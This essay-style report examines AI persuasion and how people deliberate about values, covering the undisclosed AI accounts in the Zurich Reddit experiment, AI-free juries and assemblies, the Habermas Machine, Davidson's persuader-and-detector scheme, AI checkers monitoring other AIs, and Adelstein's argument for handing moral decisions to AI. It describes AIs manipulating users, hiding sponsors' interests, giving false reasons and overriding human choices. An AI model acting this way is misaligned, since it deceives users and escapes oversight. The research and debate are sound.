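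The companies that sell AI assistants have a similar motive, because a believer's filter makes the product less useful to any business that wants to influence him. On an evening when he felt lonely, the assistant could bring up relaxing the filter, using persuasion to get his permission for more of it.

Banning AI from the consent process entirely would also have costs. A review of language models in informed consent, introduced in MRCT Center's *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* (2026), notes that the usual forms are long and too hard for most participants to read. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that nobody decides entirely alone, since people depend on advice from others and on aids such as maps and calculators, so an AI that explains a medical choice may make the patient more autonomous. Using AI in this way is compatible with protecting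 consent if the AI that explains the choice has nothing to gain from the answer. For an assistant's settings, the company could be required to use a fixed form that outsiders can inspect, and the assistant could be forbidden to suggest changes to it.

Even a neutral form can't help someone whose views have already shifted without her noticing. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots could change attitudes on contentious policies by appealing to particular values. It warns that users may mistake the chatbot's arguments for a clearer understanding of their own views. If the woman renews her chatbot's permission to discuss animals after a year of such conversations, her decision may partly reflect what the chatbot taught her. She would do better to decide after some weeks without it.

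### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to it. They ran the test on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts without revealing that the comments came from AI.

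*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how the system worked. For some posts, a language model inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Other models wrote 16 possible replies, a judge model picked one, and the account posted it after an average delay of about 15 minutes. Replies that used the profile won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without it, 9% for replies from a model trained on past winning comments, and about 3% for human comments. These rates exclude posts that users later deleted, which were more than half of the total, and a delta doesn't show that the change of mind lasted.

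The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had chosen a place where people ask for arguments against their views. This is a real defence, but users had consented to persuasion by other people, not by AI. The forum's rules barred undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that people "do not come here to discuss their views with AI", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The accounts had also posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and readers give such testimony weight because they think the writer lived through it.

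The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. Reddit prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, as 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported. These responses came after the team had told the moderators about the experiment. The forum had set its limit in advance and in writing, but for four months only the researchers knew they were breaking it, and no user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

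## The case for deliberation without AI

An AI-free space is a time, place or procedure for deliberation that excludes AI advice and AI-made content. People who want to reason together without AI need a rule that binds the whole group, because each person can switch off only their own assistant. Such a rule is easier to enforce in a physical room than on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where the moderators couldn't see who was typing.

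### What an AI-free space protects

The case for spaces without AI starts from how readily people defer, and it doesn't depend on AI giving bad advice. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would misjudge the length of a line if everyone else in the room had just done so. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a version with moral dilemmas, in which 165 people saw answers that contradicted accepted moral norms. The answers came from a human majority, an AI that replied briefly, or an AI that also explained its choices. The AI that explained its choices swayed people about as much as the majority did. Responding to reasons is part of good deliberation, but these reasons supported answers that most people would reject, and someone alone with an AI has nobody else to ask what is wrong with its reasons.

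Deference does more damage when many people defer to the same source. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if they all follow one AI model that is right 60% of the time, that falls to 60%. Many questions of value may have no right answer, but a group that thinks independently is still more likely to include someone who notices an objection.

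Evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is stronger for writing than for political opinions. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that when writers got story ideas from an AI, readers rated their stories more highly, but the stories were more alike. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models, each from a different company. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The six models changed people's views in very similar ways, so switching to another company's assistant may add little variety. But the spread of opinion grew slightly, by an amount that wasn't significantly different from the growth in the control group. People who consult similar models may hear the same considerations and still disagree.

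AI-free spaces would also let people practise deliberating. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare abilities such as examining one's own values, listening and working through conflict to muscles that weaken without exercise. They work with DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study a public question and make recommendations. They borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer, who asks what happens to people's abilities when they lose a tool they have used. People who learned arithmetic on an abacus, for example, can still do it without one.

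Liu, Christian and colleagues ran this test on fractions and reading comprehension in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In their second experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. The difference was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for answers.

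| How people used the AI | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had access to it | 77% | 7% |
| Had access but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |
| Mostly for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Mostly for answers | 65% | 13% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the table can't prove that asking for answers caused the drop, although the groups scored about equally on a pretest. Nobody knows whether moral reasoning declines in the same way after 15 minutes of help, but if it does, people may not notice.

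Finally, measuring how AI changes a society's values requires knowing how people reason without it. Hewitt and colleagues took this baseline from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. Two of their four polls date from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly uses surveys of 407 members of twelve human assemblies as a benchmark for debates between AI agents. Old surveys can't supply a baseline for new questions, such as what people owe to digital minds, so researchers will need some groups to deliberate on those questions without AI.

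### How juries, conclaves and assemblies keep influence out

Courts have long worried about what jurors hear outside the courtroom. Judges usually tell jurors to avoid news about the case, but in a few trials they sequester the jurors, housing them in a hotel under guard. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial in Los Angeles spent 265 days this way. Deputies escorted them, monitored their phone calls and kept coverage of the trial from them. The strain was considerable, and the judge dismissed ten of the original 24 jurors and alternates.

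England relies more on criminal law. Under the Juries Act 1974, as amended in 2015, a juror who researches the case during the trial can go to prison for up to two years. The Act counts asking a question and searching the internet as research, so it would almost certainly cover consulting a chatbot. Judges can also order jurors to hand over their phones. These measures cost far less than keeping jurors in a hotel, but a juror who asks a chatbot at home probably won't be caught.

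The conclave, the meeting at which Catholic cardinals elect a pope, has the strictest rules. The Vatican's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996) forbids cardinals to write to or phone anyone outside, read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television until the election ends, except for grave and urgent reasons. It bans recording and transmitting equipment partly to protect the cardinals from "possible threats to their independence of judgment". Technicians sweep the Sistine Chapel for hidden devices, and anyone who happens to meet a cardinal may not talk to him. Cardinals and staff swear an oath of secrecy, and staff who break it face automatic excommunication.

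The ban lasts until someone wins two-thirds of the votes, which took two days in 2025. The Vatican switched off mobile phone signals across its territory at 3 pm on 7 May and restored them after the result, according to Travel Tomorrow (2025). Accounts differ on what happened to the 133 cardinals' phones. The Journal reported that officials had put them in sealed bags labelled with the cardinals' names, but Ara quoted a Vatican spokesman as saying that the cardinals would be trusted to leave their phones in their rooms and would not be searched. In either case, jammers provided a backup.

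Isolation can also pressure people to agree. The longest conclave, in Viterbo, lasted from 1268 to 1271. Fortune (2025) describes how the townspeople tore the roof off the palace and fed the cardinals bread and water to hurry them up. A group that can't go home until it agrees may settle for a view that few of its members hold. An AI-free space for reflection on values should therefore close at a fixed time and not require consensus.

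Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, and its members went home in between. A device-free assembly could collect phones, laptops and smart glasses each morning and return them each evening. Members would work from a printed briefing that people with opposing views had checked, and question human experts in person. Staff could enforce the rule during sessions by watching the room, but overnight they would have to rely on members' promises to follow it. Members would need a landline for emergencies, and anyone who depends on a device for hearing or speech would have to keep it.

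### Views that people formed with AI beforehand

Secluding people doesn't remove the opinions they already hold. Cardinals wait at least fifteen days before starting a papal election, and the Vatican's rules expressly allow them to exchange views about it beforehand. The rules don't mention asking a chatbot about the candidates during that time. Even after the cardinals are secluded, they can compare opinions over dinner, as a church historian explains in Rome Reports' *Top Secret Conclave*.

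In American trials, lawyers and the judge question potential jurors and dismiss those who seem unable to set aside what they have heard. An assembly could similarly ask people whether they had discussed its topic with an AI and turn away those who had. But this would exclude much of the public, and the people who remained would probably differ from everyone else in age, work and attitude to technology. It would also punish people for how they came to believe something, which is hard to reconcile with freedom of thought.

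It is better to let people bring these views and defend them without AI help. The woman whose chatbot persuaded her that eating hens is fine would have to explain why, in her own words, to a farmer and a vegetarian. If she can't reconstruct the argument, she learns something about how she came to hold the view. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* raises the related worry that people who have explored a topic with a chatbot may arrive with answers rather than questions.

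This safeguard fails if similar chatbots have already persuaded most members, since few would be left to object. Organisers could check for this by privately surveying members before the first session about their views and which AI systems they have consulted. If they had also surveyed members at recruitment, they could see how much opinion had shifted in the meantime.

### The Habermas Machine

Excluding AI means giving up real benefits, and the best-known evidence for them comes from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator and tested it on 5,734 British adults. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

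Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and gave the group the top few statements to rank. Members then criticised the winner in writing, the system produced revised versions, and the members ranked those too. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

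To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and paid one member of each to mediate, with a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the system's. Participants chose the system's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals. They took several minutes to write a statement, while the system took seconds.

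The process also changed opinions. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people in a separate experiment read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their agreement didn't change. But people couldn't talk to each other in either case, so the result doesn't show that AI mediation works better than ordinary conversation. Groups also converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the benefit may come from mediation rather than AI. If so, a group of five with a good human mediator would lose little by excluding AI.

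The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority views. People in the minority made up 29% of each divided group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these changes. But all the participants used the AI, so we can't tell whether their views would have changed as much without it.

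Critics object to the machine's goal as well as its method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's autonomy, and that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim at consensus. DemocracyNext doubts that the procedure counts as deliberation, because participants never meet. The objection to maximising agreement matters most for reflection on values. People can endorse a statement because it is fair or because its wording hides what they disagree about, and the machine's training rewards both equally. A narrow ban on belief-change objectives wouldn't cover the machine, because it doesn't push people towards a position chosen in advance.

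### Trials since 2025 and the costs of exclusion

Later trials have given AI smaller roles. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Discussions in the chatbot groups were 0.31 standard deviations better than in the video groups and 0.27 better than in the writing groups. The improvement was greatest in groups that disagreed.

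The AI model that acted as the chatbot also assigned these scores. The researchers compared its ratings with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which gives some reassurance. More worrying for reflection on values, people who used the chatbot changed their opinions before the group met, while the others changed theirs during the discussion. Part of the deliberation had moved from a conversation among equals to a private one with a machine, although the chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and its questions may simply have helped people think. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that people may come to rely too much on this kind of "AI reflector" while still forming an opinion.

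Automation has saved organisers much money and effort. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. Its software manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet members to speak and can suggest arguments that the group has neglected. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. Online meetings also help carers and people who can't travel, but an online assembly can hardly stop its members from opening a chatbot in another window. An AI-free assembly would therefore usually have to meet in person and pay for travel, rooms and moderators.

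Deliberation without AI would also be slower, especially with many participants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Human staff would need far longer to do this. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation doesn't reduce the work of members, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. People may also need the extra time when they are changing their minds about something important.

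Translation is harder to give up. At an assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 people deliberated in seven languages, and an AI tool gave each of them a summary of the day in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it. Without AI, the organisers would have had to provide interpreters for every language or leave out some residents. DemocracyNext considers translation, captioning and transcription almost harmless to people's skills, because they don't replace any deliberation. A sensible rule would allow these uses and require organisers to keep the original recordings, so that anyone could check a disputed translation.

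Without AI, members would also lose an expert who is always available. Human experts can answer only a few questions in an afternoon, and long briefings favour people with more education and free time. AI can explain a document at whatever level a reader needs. It can also help someone who struggles to write put a view into words, though it may misunderstand them. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write non-standard English, and that one-to-one coaching carries added risks of manipulation. But without such help, an assembly may hear mostly from its most fluent members. MacAskill worries that people may rely on AI too little.

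### Partial designs

An assembly could let AI supply facts but not recommendations. This would keep much of the benefit of having an expert on hand, but the AI could still steer people by choosing which facts to mention. Organisers could limit the AI to a briefing that both sides had approved, give every table the same answers and publish the log. They could also use AI only to sort members' questions for human experts. The Stanford platform's data already lets organisers combine questions from many small groups within minutes.

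Another design has people commit to a view before they consult AI. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. As a group, these reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did, but people rated the most effective designs worst.

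Both experiments concerned factual tasks. On political questions, recording an opinion beforehand offers limited protection. Everyone in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment rated the proposals before chatting, yet about 44% of those who discussed them with a model said afterwards that it had changed their views. A person can give a rating in seconds without having any reasons for it. Writing down one's reasons, and what would change one's mind, might do more, because the person could later check whether the AI had answered those reasons or just drawn attention away from them. The writing should stay private, since people find it harder to abandon a position they have announced.

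The most informative design would randomly assign some groups to deliberate with AI and others without, then compare them. It would need many people. If 100 people deliberate each way and about half support a proposal, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the two sets:

1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.14

Organisers would need about 770 people on each side to bring this margin down to 5 points. In practice they would need more, because people at the same table influence one another. Several assemblies on the same question could pool their results.

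A gap wouldn't show which groups had reasoned better, because the AI groups might have learned something that the others missed. But if their views moved consistently towards the interests of the company that made the model, investigators would have reason to check whether the model had influenced them. Researchers would also need to control for the effect of answering a survey twice. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that in two large forums, opinions drew closer together on at least 97% of questions among people who hadn't deliberated.

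The comparison also depends on the AI-free groups not using AI. If half their members ask a chatbot about the topic at home, the two sets of groups will look more alike and the AI will seem less influential than it is. Organisers could run the whole session in one day, so that members don't go home partway through, or ask members afterwards whether they used a chatbot, with no penalty for saying yes.

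## The case for AI help with reflection instead of limits

An assembly that excludes AI also gives up whatever AI could have taught its members. Some writers think that loss is a greater danger than AI's influence. People often reason badly about values on their own, and advanced AI will soon raise harder questions, such as what rights digital minds should have. If people keep AI out of their thinking, they will have to answer these questions with the judgement they have now.

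### MacAskill on deliberative AI

In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill argues for using AI to help people reflect instead of limiting it. He calls systems that help people reason and make decisions "deliberative AI". He accepts that the dangers are real. New ideas could arrive faster than anyone can follow, and whoever first had very persuasive AI could gain power from it. AI could also produce clever arguments for so many claims, true and false, that people wouldn't know which systems to trust.

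He still thinks the benefits could well exceed the costs if people handle the technology properly. AI could warn people of coming problems, catch subtle but serious mistakes and help them reflect on morality. He guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. Some people will distrust AI, and privacy concerns and purchasing rules may keep governments from using the best systems. If AI progress becomes very fast, the usual delay in adopting a new technology could mean that people make the most important decisions before they start using AI advice.

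These reasons apply better to governments than to individuals. A ministry may need years to approve new software, while the woman with doubts about meat can open a chatbot tonight. Citizens could rely too much on chatbots for their values while officials ignore good advice about pandemics.

MacAskill wants developers to build helpful applications sooner, such as fact-checkers, forecasters and coaches for career decisions. He also proposes an independent agency that would rate AI models on how well their users form beliefs and make decisions. It would test whether a model is accurate, argues well and can detect when it is making things up, and whether users understand an issue better afterwards. It would mark a model down for statements that are true but misleading, such as a summary that mentions only some of the studies about hens. The agency could ask users to state the best arguments on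 each side, which would measure their understanding without requiring the agency to decide whether eating hens is wrong.

Such an agency would need income from someone other than the developers it rates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities that later failed had received top ratings.

MacAskill also hopes that AI advisers will push back on their users, "gently guiding the user to have more enlightened aims". He would rather give these advisers a good method of moral reasoning than a fixed set of values, because an AI with a slightly wrong method may correct it, while an AI with slightly wrong values is more likely to preserve them. But he doubts companies will build such advisers, since they want models to give predictable answers and avoid controversy. Supporters of limits fear this kind of guidance because the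 AI would decide which aims are enlightened and lead people towards them.

### Tools that flag rhetoric and add context

Some tools would help people judge arguments without recommending a conclusion. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several that developers could begin building with current models. One would highlight misleading rhetoric in whatever a person is reading. The software splits an article into claims, including implied ones, then looks up the works the article cites and other background. Classifiers trained on particular faults, such as selective quotation or insinuation, mark possible problems. The software then estimates how serious each problem is and underlines only those worth the reader's attention, with a one-line explanation. Writers could run the same check on their own drafts.

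The cost depends on how many people share the result. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page, gets through 600 sentences. If the software queries a model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each time, it needs

600 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens

for an hour's reading. At late-2025 prices this would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds, which is too much for most individuals but cheap for an article with thousands of readers.

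Another tool would extend community notes from the social media site X to the rest of the web. On X, users write notes that correct or add to a post, and a note appears only if people from across the political spectrum find it helpful. In Forethought's version, AI would write the notes and predict which ones would win broad approval, so that a correction could appear before a false story spread. Readers' ratings would then show whether the predictions were right.

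Both tools help more with the facts in a moral argument than with the values. A note could correct a false figure about how much space hens have, but a note arguing that their suffering matters would need approval from people who eat them. Where nearly everyone shares a moral mistake, the approval rule would block notes that challenge it, as it would have blocked an argument against slavery in Aristotle's Athens. The rhetoric tool has a similar weakness. It flags emotionally loaded language, but an accurate description of a battery cage may upset a reader, and her distress may be how she discovers she cares about hens.

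In Forethought's podcast episode *AI for Civilizational Sanity*, the researcher Rose Hadshar discusses how such tools might move from individual use into the background of public life. They would then help more people, but few would still choose them or check how they work, so an error or bias in one tool could affect a whole society.

### Davidson's proposal to study manipulation

A tool that highlights manipulation can flag only the tricks its makers know about. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2022), the AI researcher Tom Davidson proposes finding unknown tricks by having AI deliberately manipulate people in a secure setting.

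1. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, for instance about science or history. They train a "persuader" AI to convince people of both kinds, using whatever works.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms that humans can understand and check.
3. Simpler "detector" AIs learn to recognise those techniques.
4. The persuader tries again on people who now have a detector's help, so it has to find new techniques. The researchers repeat the process until it stops finding any.

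The public would get the detectors but never the persuader. Researchers would repeat the process for each new generation of AI, so that the detectors could already recognize its tricks when people began to use it.

Davidson aims to separate two kinds of persuasion. A symmetric technique works almost as well for false claims as for true ones, as flattery often does. An asymmetric technique works much better for true claims. A step-by-step proof is an example, because the listener can check each step. Developers could reward AI advisers for using asymmetric techniques. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy instruction weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them, which suggests that this is possible.

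A detector could also report how often dishonest advisers use a technique. Suppose a technique is three times as common in dishonest arguments as in honest ones, and one argument in ten is dishonest. When the detector flags the technique, the probability that the argument is dishonest becomes

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

The reader should take more care, but three times out of four the flagged argument is honest.

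Davidson doesn't expect the method to work against superintelligent AI, which might use techniques no human could understand. He also acknowledges that the method would miss some manipulation by omission, such as an AI that never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. The chatbot with a sponsor in the meat trade manipulates in much the same way, so researchers would have to compare many of its answers to catch it.

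Training the detectors, like Finnveden's tests of possible laws, requires claims known to be true or false, so it can't use moral claims. Detectors trained on historical claims could still flag an argument about hens that uses "natural" in two senses, but they might miss tricks that work only in ethics.

The research could also do harm. A commenter on *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* pointed out that any technique the research discovered would be valuable to autocrats, criminals and advertisers, and would stay dangerous until everyone had a defence. A ban on belief-change objectives would also prohibit training the persuader. A government that wanted both the ban and the detectors would have to license a few secure laboratories to do this training, much as governments control research on dangerous viruses.

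### Assistants that record a user's values

Detectors examine the argument, but an assistant could also help a person keep track of her own values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose "value-stewardship agents", which would record what a user cares about in a form she can inspect and dispute. If she said she wanted to live healthily, the assistant would ask what she meant. She might care about enjoying exercise more than about her blood test results, and an assistant that pursued only the results would gradually push aside what she wanted.

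Klingefjord and colleagues developed one method for eliciting values. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. Some people began with "don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, after reflection, named considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

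That figure shows that people accepted the procedure, but it doesn't show that the interviews only uncovered values they already had. The questions came from the model, and someone whose answer changes from a rule in the Bible to the importance of mentors may have clarified her view or adopted a milder one that the model tends toward. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what a user would have said unprompted from suggestions she merely accepted.

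A dated record would help with this problem if the user wrote the first version herself. After a year, the woman could see when "hens don't matter much" became "hens matter" and reread the conversations from that week. But a sponsor could also use the record to learn which arguments were likely to work on her, so she would need to keep it where the company behind the assistant couldn't read it.

### AI as a check on other AI

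A second AI could question the one a user is talking to, on the user's behalf. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI could sit in on a consultation with a doctor or financial broker, explain the jargon, look for conflicts of interest and recommend questions to ask. It could do the same during a conversation with another company's chatbot.

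Davidson describes a stronger method, which he calls cross-examination. Investigators restart a copy of an AI from the moment before it made a choice, change one detail and see whether it chooses the same way. Suppose the woman's chatbot says it left out a study about hens because the study was small. The investigators give a copy a large study with the same findings. If the copy leaves that out too, the stated reason was probably false. Nobody can do this with a human adviser, who would remember the first conversation.

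Davidson also suggests having AI critics debate the adviser in front of a human judge. He expects this to work only while the judge can follow the argument, and he worries that both sides might manipulate her. The checking systems would have to improve as quickly as the systems they check. Simple detectors have an advantage because an AI that can do little besides recognise known tricks is less able to conspire with the AI it monitors.

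Even an honest checker could weaken a user's judgement if she stopped looking for faults herself. Marchal and colleagues therefore want AI to support people's reasoning instead of replacing it. For example, if a user has made notes for an essay, the AI could ask what she thinks of their structure before offering to write the essay. Marchal and colleagues expect some users to find this unhelpful or pedantic, and a company that competes for customers may then drop it.

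### Handing moral decisions to AI

Some supporters of AI want it to do much more than help. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay under that pseudonym while a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects future AI to be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid change. He wants it to revise its values through philosophical reflection because he thinks fixing today's values in place would be disastrous.

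Much of Adelstein's case depends on how much value a moral mistake could destroy. On one theory of population ethics, any extra happy life makes the world better. On another, an extra life does so only if it is happy enough. A universe filled with barely happy beings could be ideal according to the first theory and worse than nothing according to the second. Adelstein guesses, without deriving the fractions from a model, that a future run on a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct theory, and that a future nobody steers would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

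He thinks advice alone wouldn't prevent such mistakes, because people often ignore moral conclusions they dislike. For example, many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. He compares letting humans overrule a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Adelstein sets strict conditions for the handover. Developers would first need strong evidence that the AI wasn't secretly pursuing other goals. The AI would also need stable values that changed only for good reasons, and a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. Professional philosophers could judge whether it was better at philosophy than the best humans. To stop any one company from seizing power, governments could require models from several developers to agree on a plan. An early handover should be reversible through some legal process. Humans might also keep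 control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

One objection is that this would disenfranchise humans. He replies that digital minds may vastly outnumber humans. If those minds deserve political rights, denying them the vote would disenfranchise far more beings, while granting it would eventually give them most of the power.

On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people could tell that an AI was better than they are at philosophy. A beginner can see that Carlsen wins his chess games, but ethics has no such clear measure of success, and a philosopher may be unable to judge work far beyond her own ability. One proposal is to have AI design the tests and evaluate its own progress, but Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough. They also considered the risk that developers would reject moral conclusions that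 seemed weird, which could lock in a mediocre outcome. But developers who accepted those conclusions couldn't tell whether they were accepting insights or errors.

Requiring several models to agree is weaker protection than it seems. Models trained on much the same text may agree because they share a mistake, and Hewitt and colleagues had already found that models from different companies had similar influence. Another idea from the podcast is to train AIs on different principles of reasoning and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Their agreement would be better evidence, especially if they had also been trained on different texts.

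MacAskill wants AI to help people reach better conclusions of their own, whereas Adelstein wants AI to act on its conclusions even where people would have rejected them. If Adelstein is right that people ignore moral advice, better AI advisers will achieve less than MacAskill hopes. But chatbots have changed people's moral values in short experiments, so a persuasive adviser might change values that a frank one can't. Its makers would then have to show that the changes were improvements.

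### Evidence that could tell help from corruption

Supporters of safeguards doubt that anyone could show this. An AI that can improve a person's values is also well placed to corrupt them. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, similarly points out that chatbots can argue people out of conspiracy theories or into them. With conspiracy theories, researchers can check the facts. If the woman gives up eggs after six months with an assistant, they have no similar way to check whether she has become wiser, and she will probably think she has either way. Edelman and colleagues, who want such assistants, list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

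Forethought suggests "flip tests", in which researchers change who benefits from an answer and keep everything else the same. For example, they could tell one copy of an assistant that its maker owns farms and another that its maker sells plant-based food. If people who talk to the two copies end up with different views about hens, the maker's interests have influenced them. Researchers can detect this problem without knowing which view is right.

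Researchers could also have the same assistant argue each side to different people. Suppose it moves people 10 points towards thinking it wrong to eat hens when told to argue for that view, and 8 points the other way when told to argue against it. If the effect of its skill, s, and the advantage of the first view, m, simply add up, then

s + m = 10 and s − m = 8, so s = 9 and m = 1

Nearly all the movement comes from the assistant's skill, so the fact that it changed someone's mind is little evidence about hens. A large m would be more encouraging but still not proof, because convenient or flattering views can be easy to argue for, as well as true ones.

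A longer trial could examine how the assistant affects people's reasoning. Researchers would randomly give some volunteers the assistant for a year, take it away for a month and then compare them with volunteers who never had it. They would ask both groups to explain their values, state the best case against them and find planted errors in new arguments. They would also show the first group the assistant's instructions and the evidence it had left out. If the assistant had helped, the first group should reason at least as well as the second and keep most of their new convictions after seeing this material. If they held their new values more firmly but could no longer explain what an opponent thinks, the assistant would have harmed them, even if those values were correct. A year may be too short, because Marchal and colleagues warn that a loss of reasoning skill could take several years to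 appear.

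## Can manipulation be defined?

A right against manipulation, a filter that blocks it and a detector that flags it all require a definition of it. Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable choice, and from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess. They disagree about how much of the influence in between counts as manipulation, and why.

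One example shows where they disagree. A man has inherited £200,000 from his aunt and is deciding whether to give half of it to a malaria charity. He talks it over with an assistant that the charity runs, and he knows the charity would like the money. The conversation could go four ways.

- In the balanced version, the assistant sets out the best reasons for giving and for keeping the money. It points out that his sister is in debt and that he has no pension.
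- In the selective version, everything the assistant tells him is true, but it mentions only facts that favour giving. It leaves out the fact that the charity already has more money than it can spend this year.
- In the guilt version, it gives him all the relevant facts, but keeps returning to the children who will die while he hesitates, and asks what his aunt would think of him.
- In the targeted version, the assistant uses a model of him, built from his past chats, to predict how far each argument would move him. It gives him the accurate arguments for giving that score highest. It also mentions his sister and his pension, so he has the facts he needs.

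The charity trained the assistant to raise donations in every version except the balanced one.

### Four philosophical tests

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The selective assistant is manipulative by this test because the man can't see what it left out.

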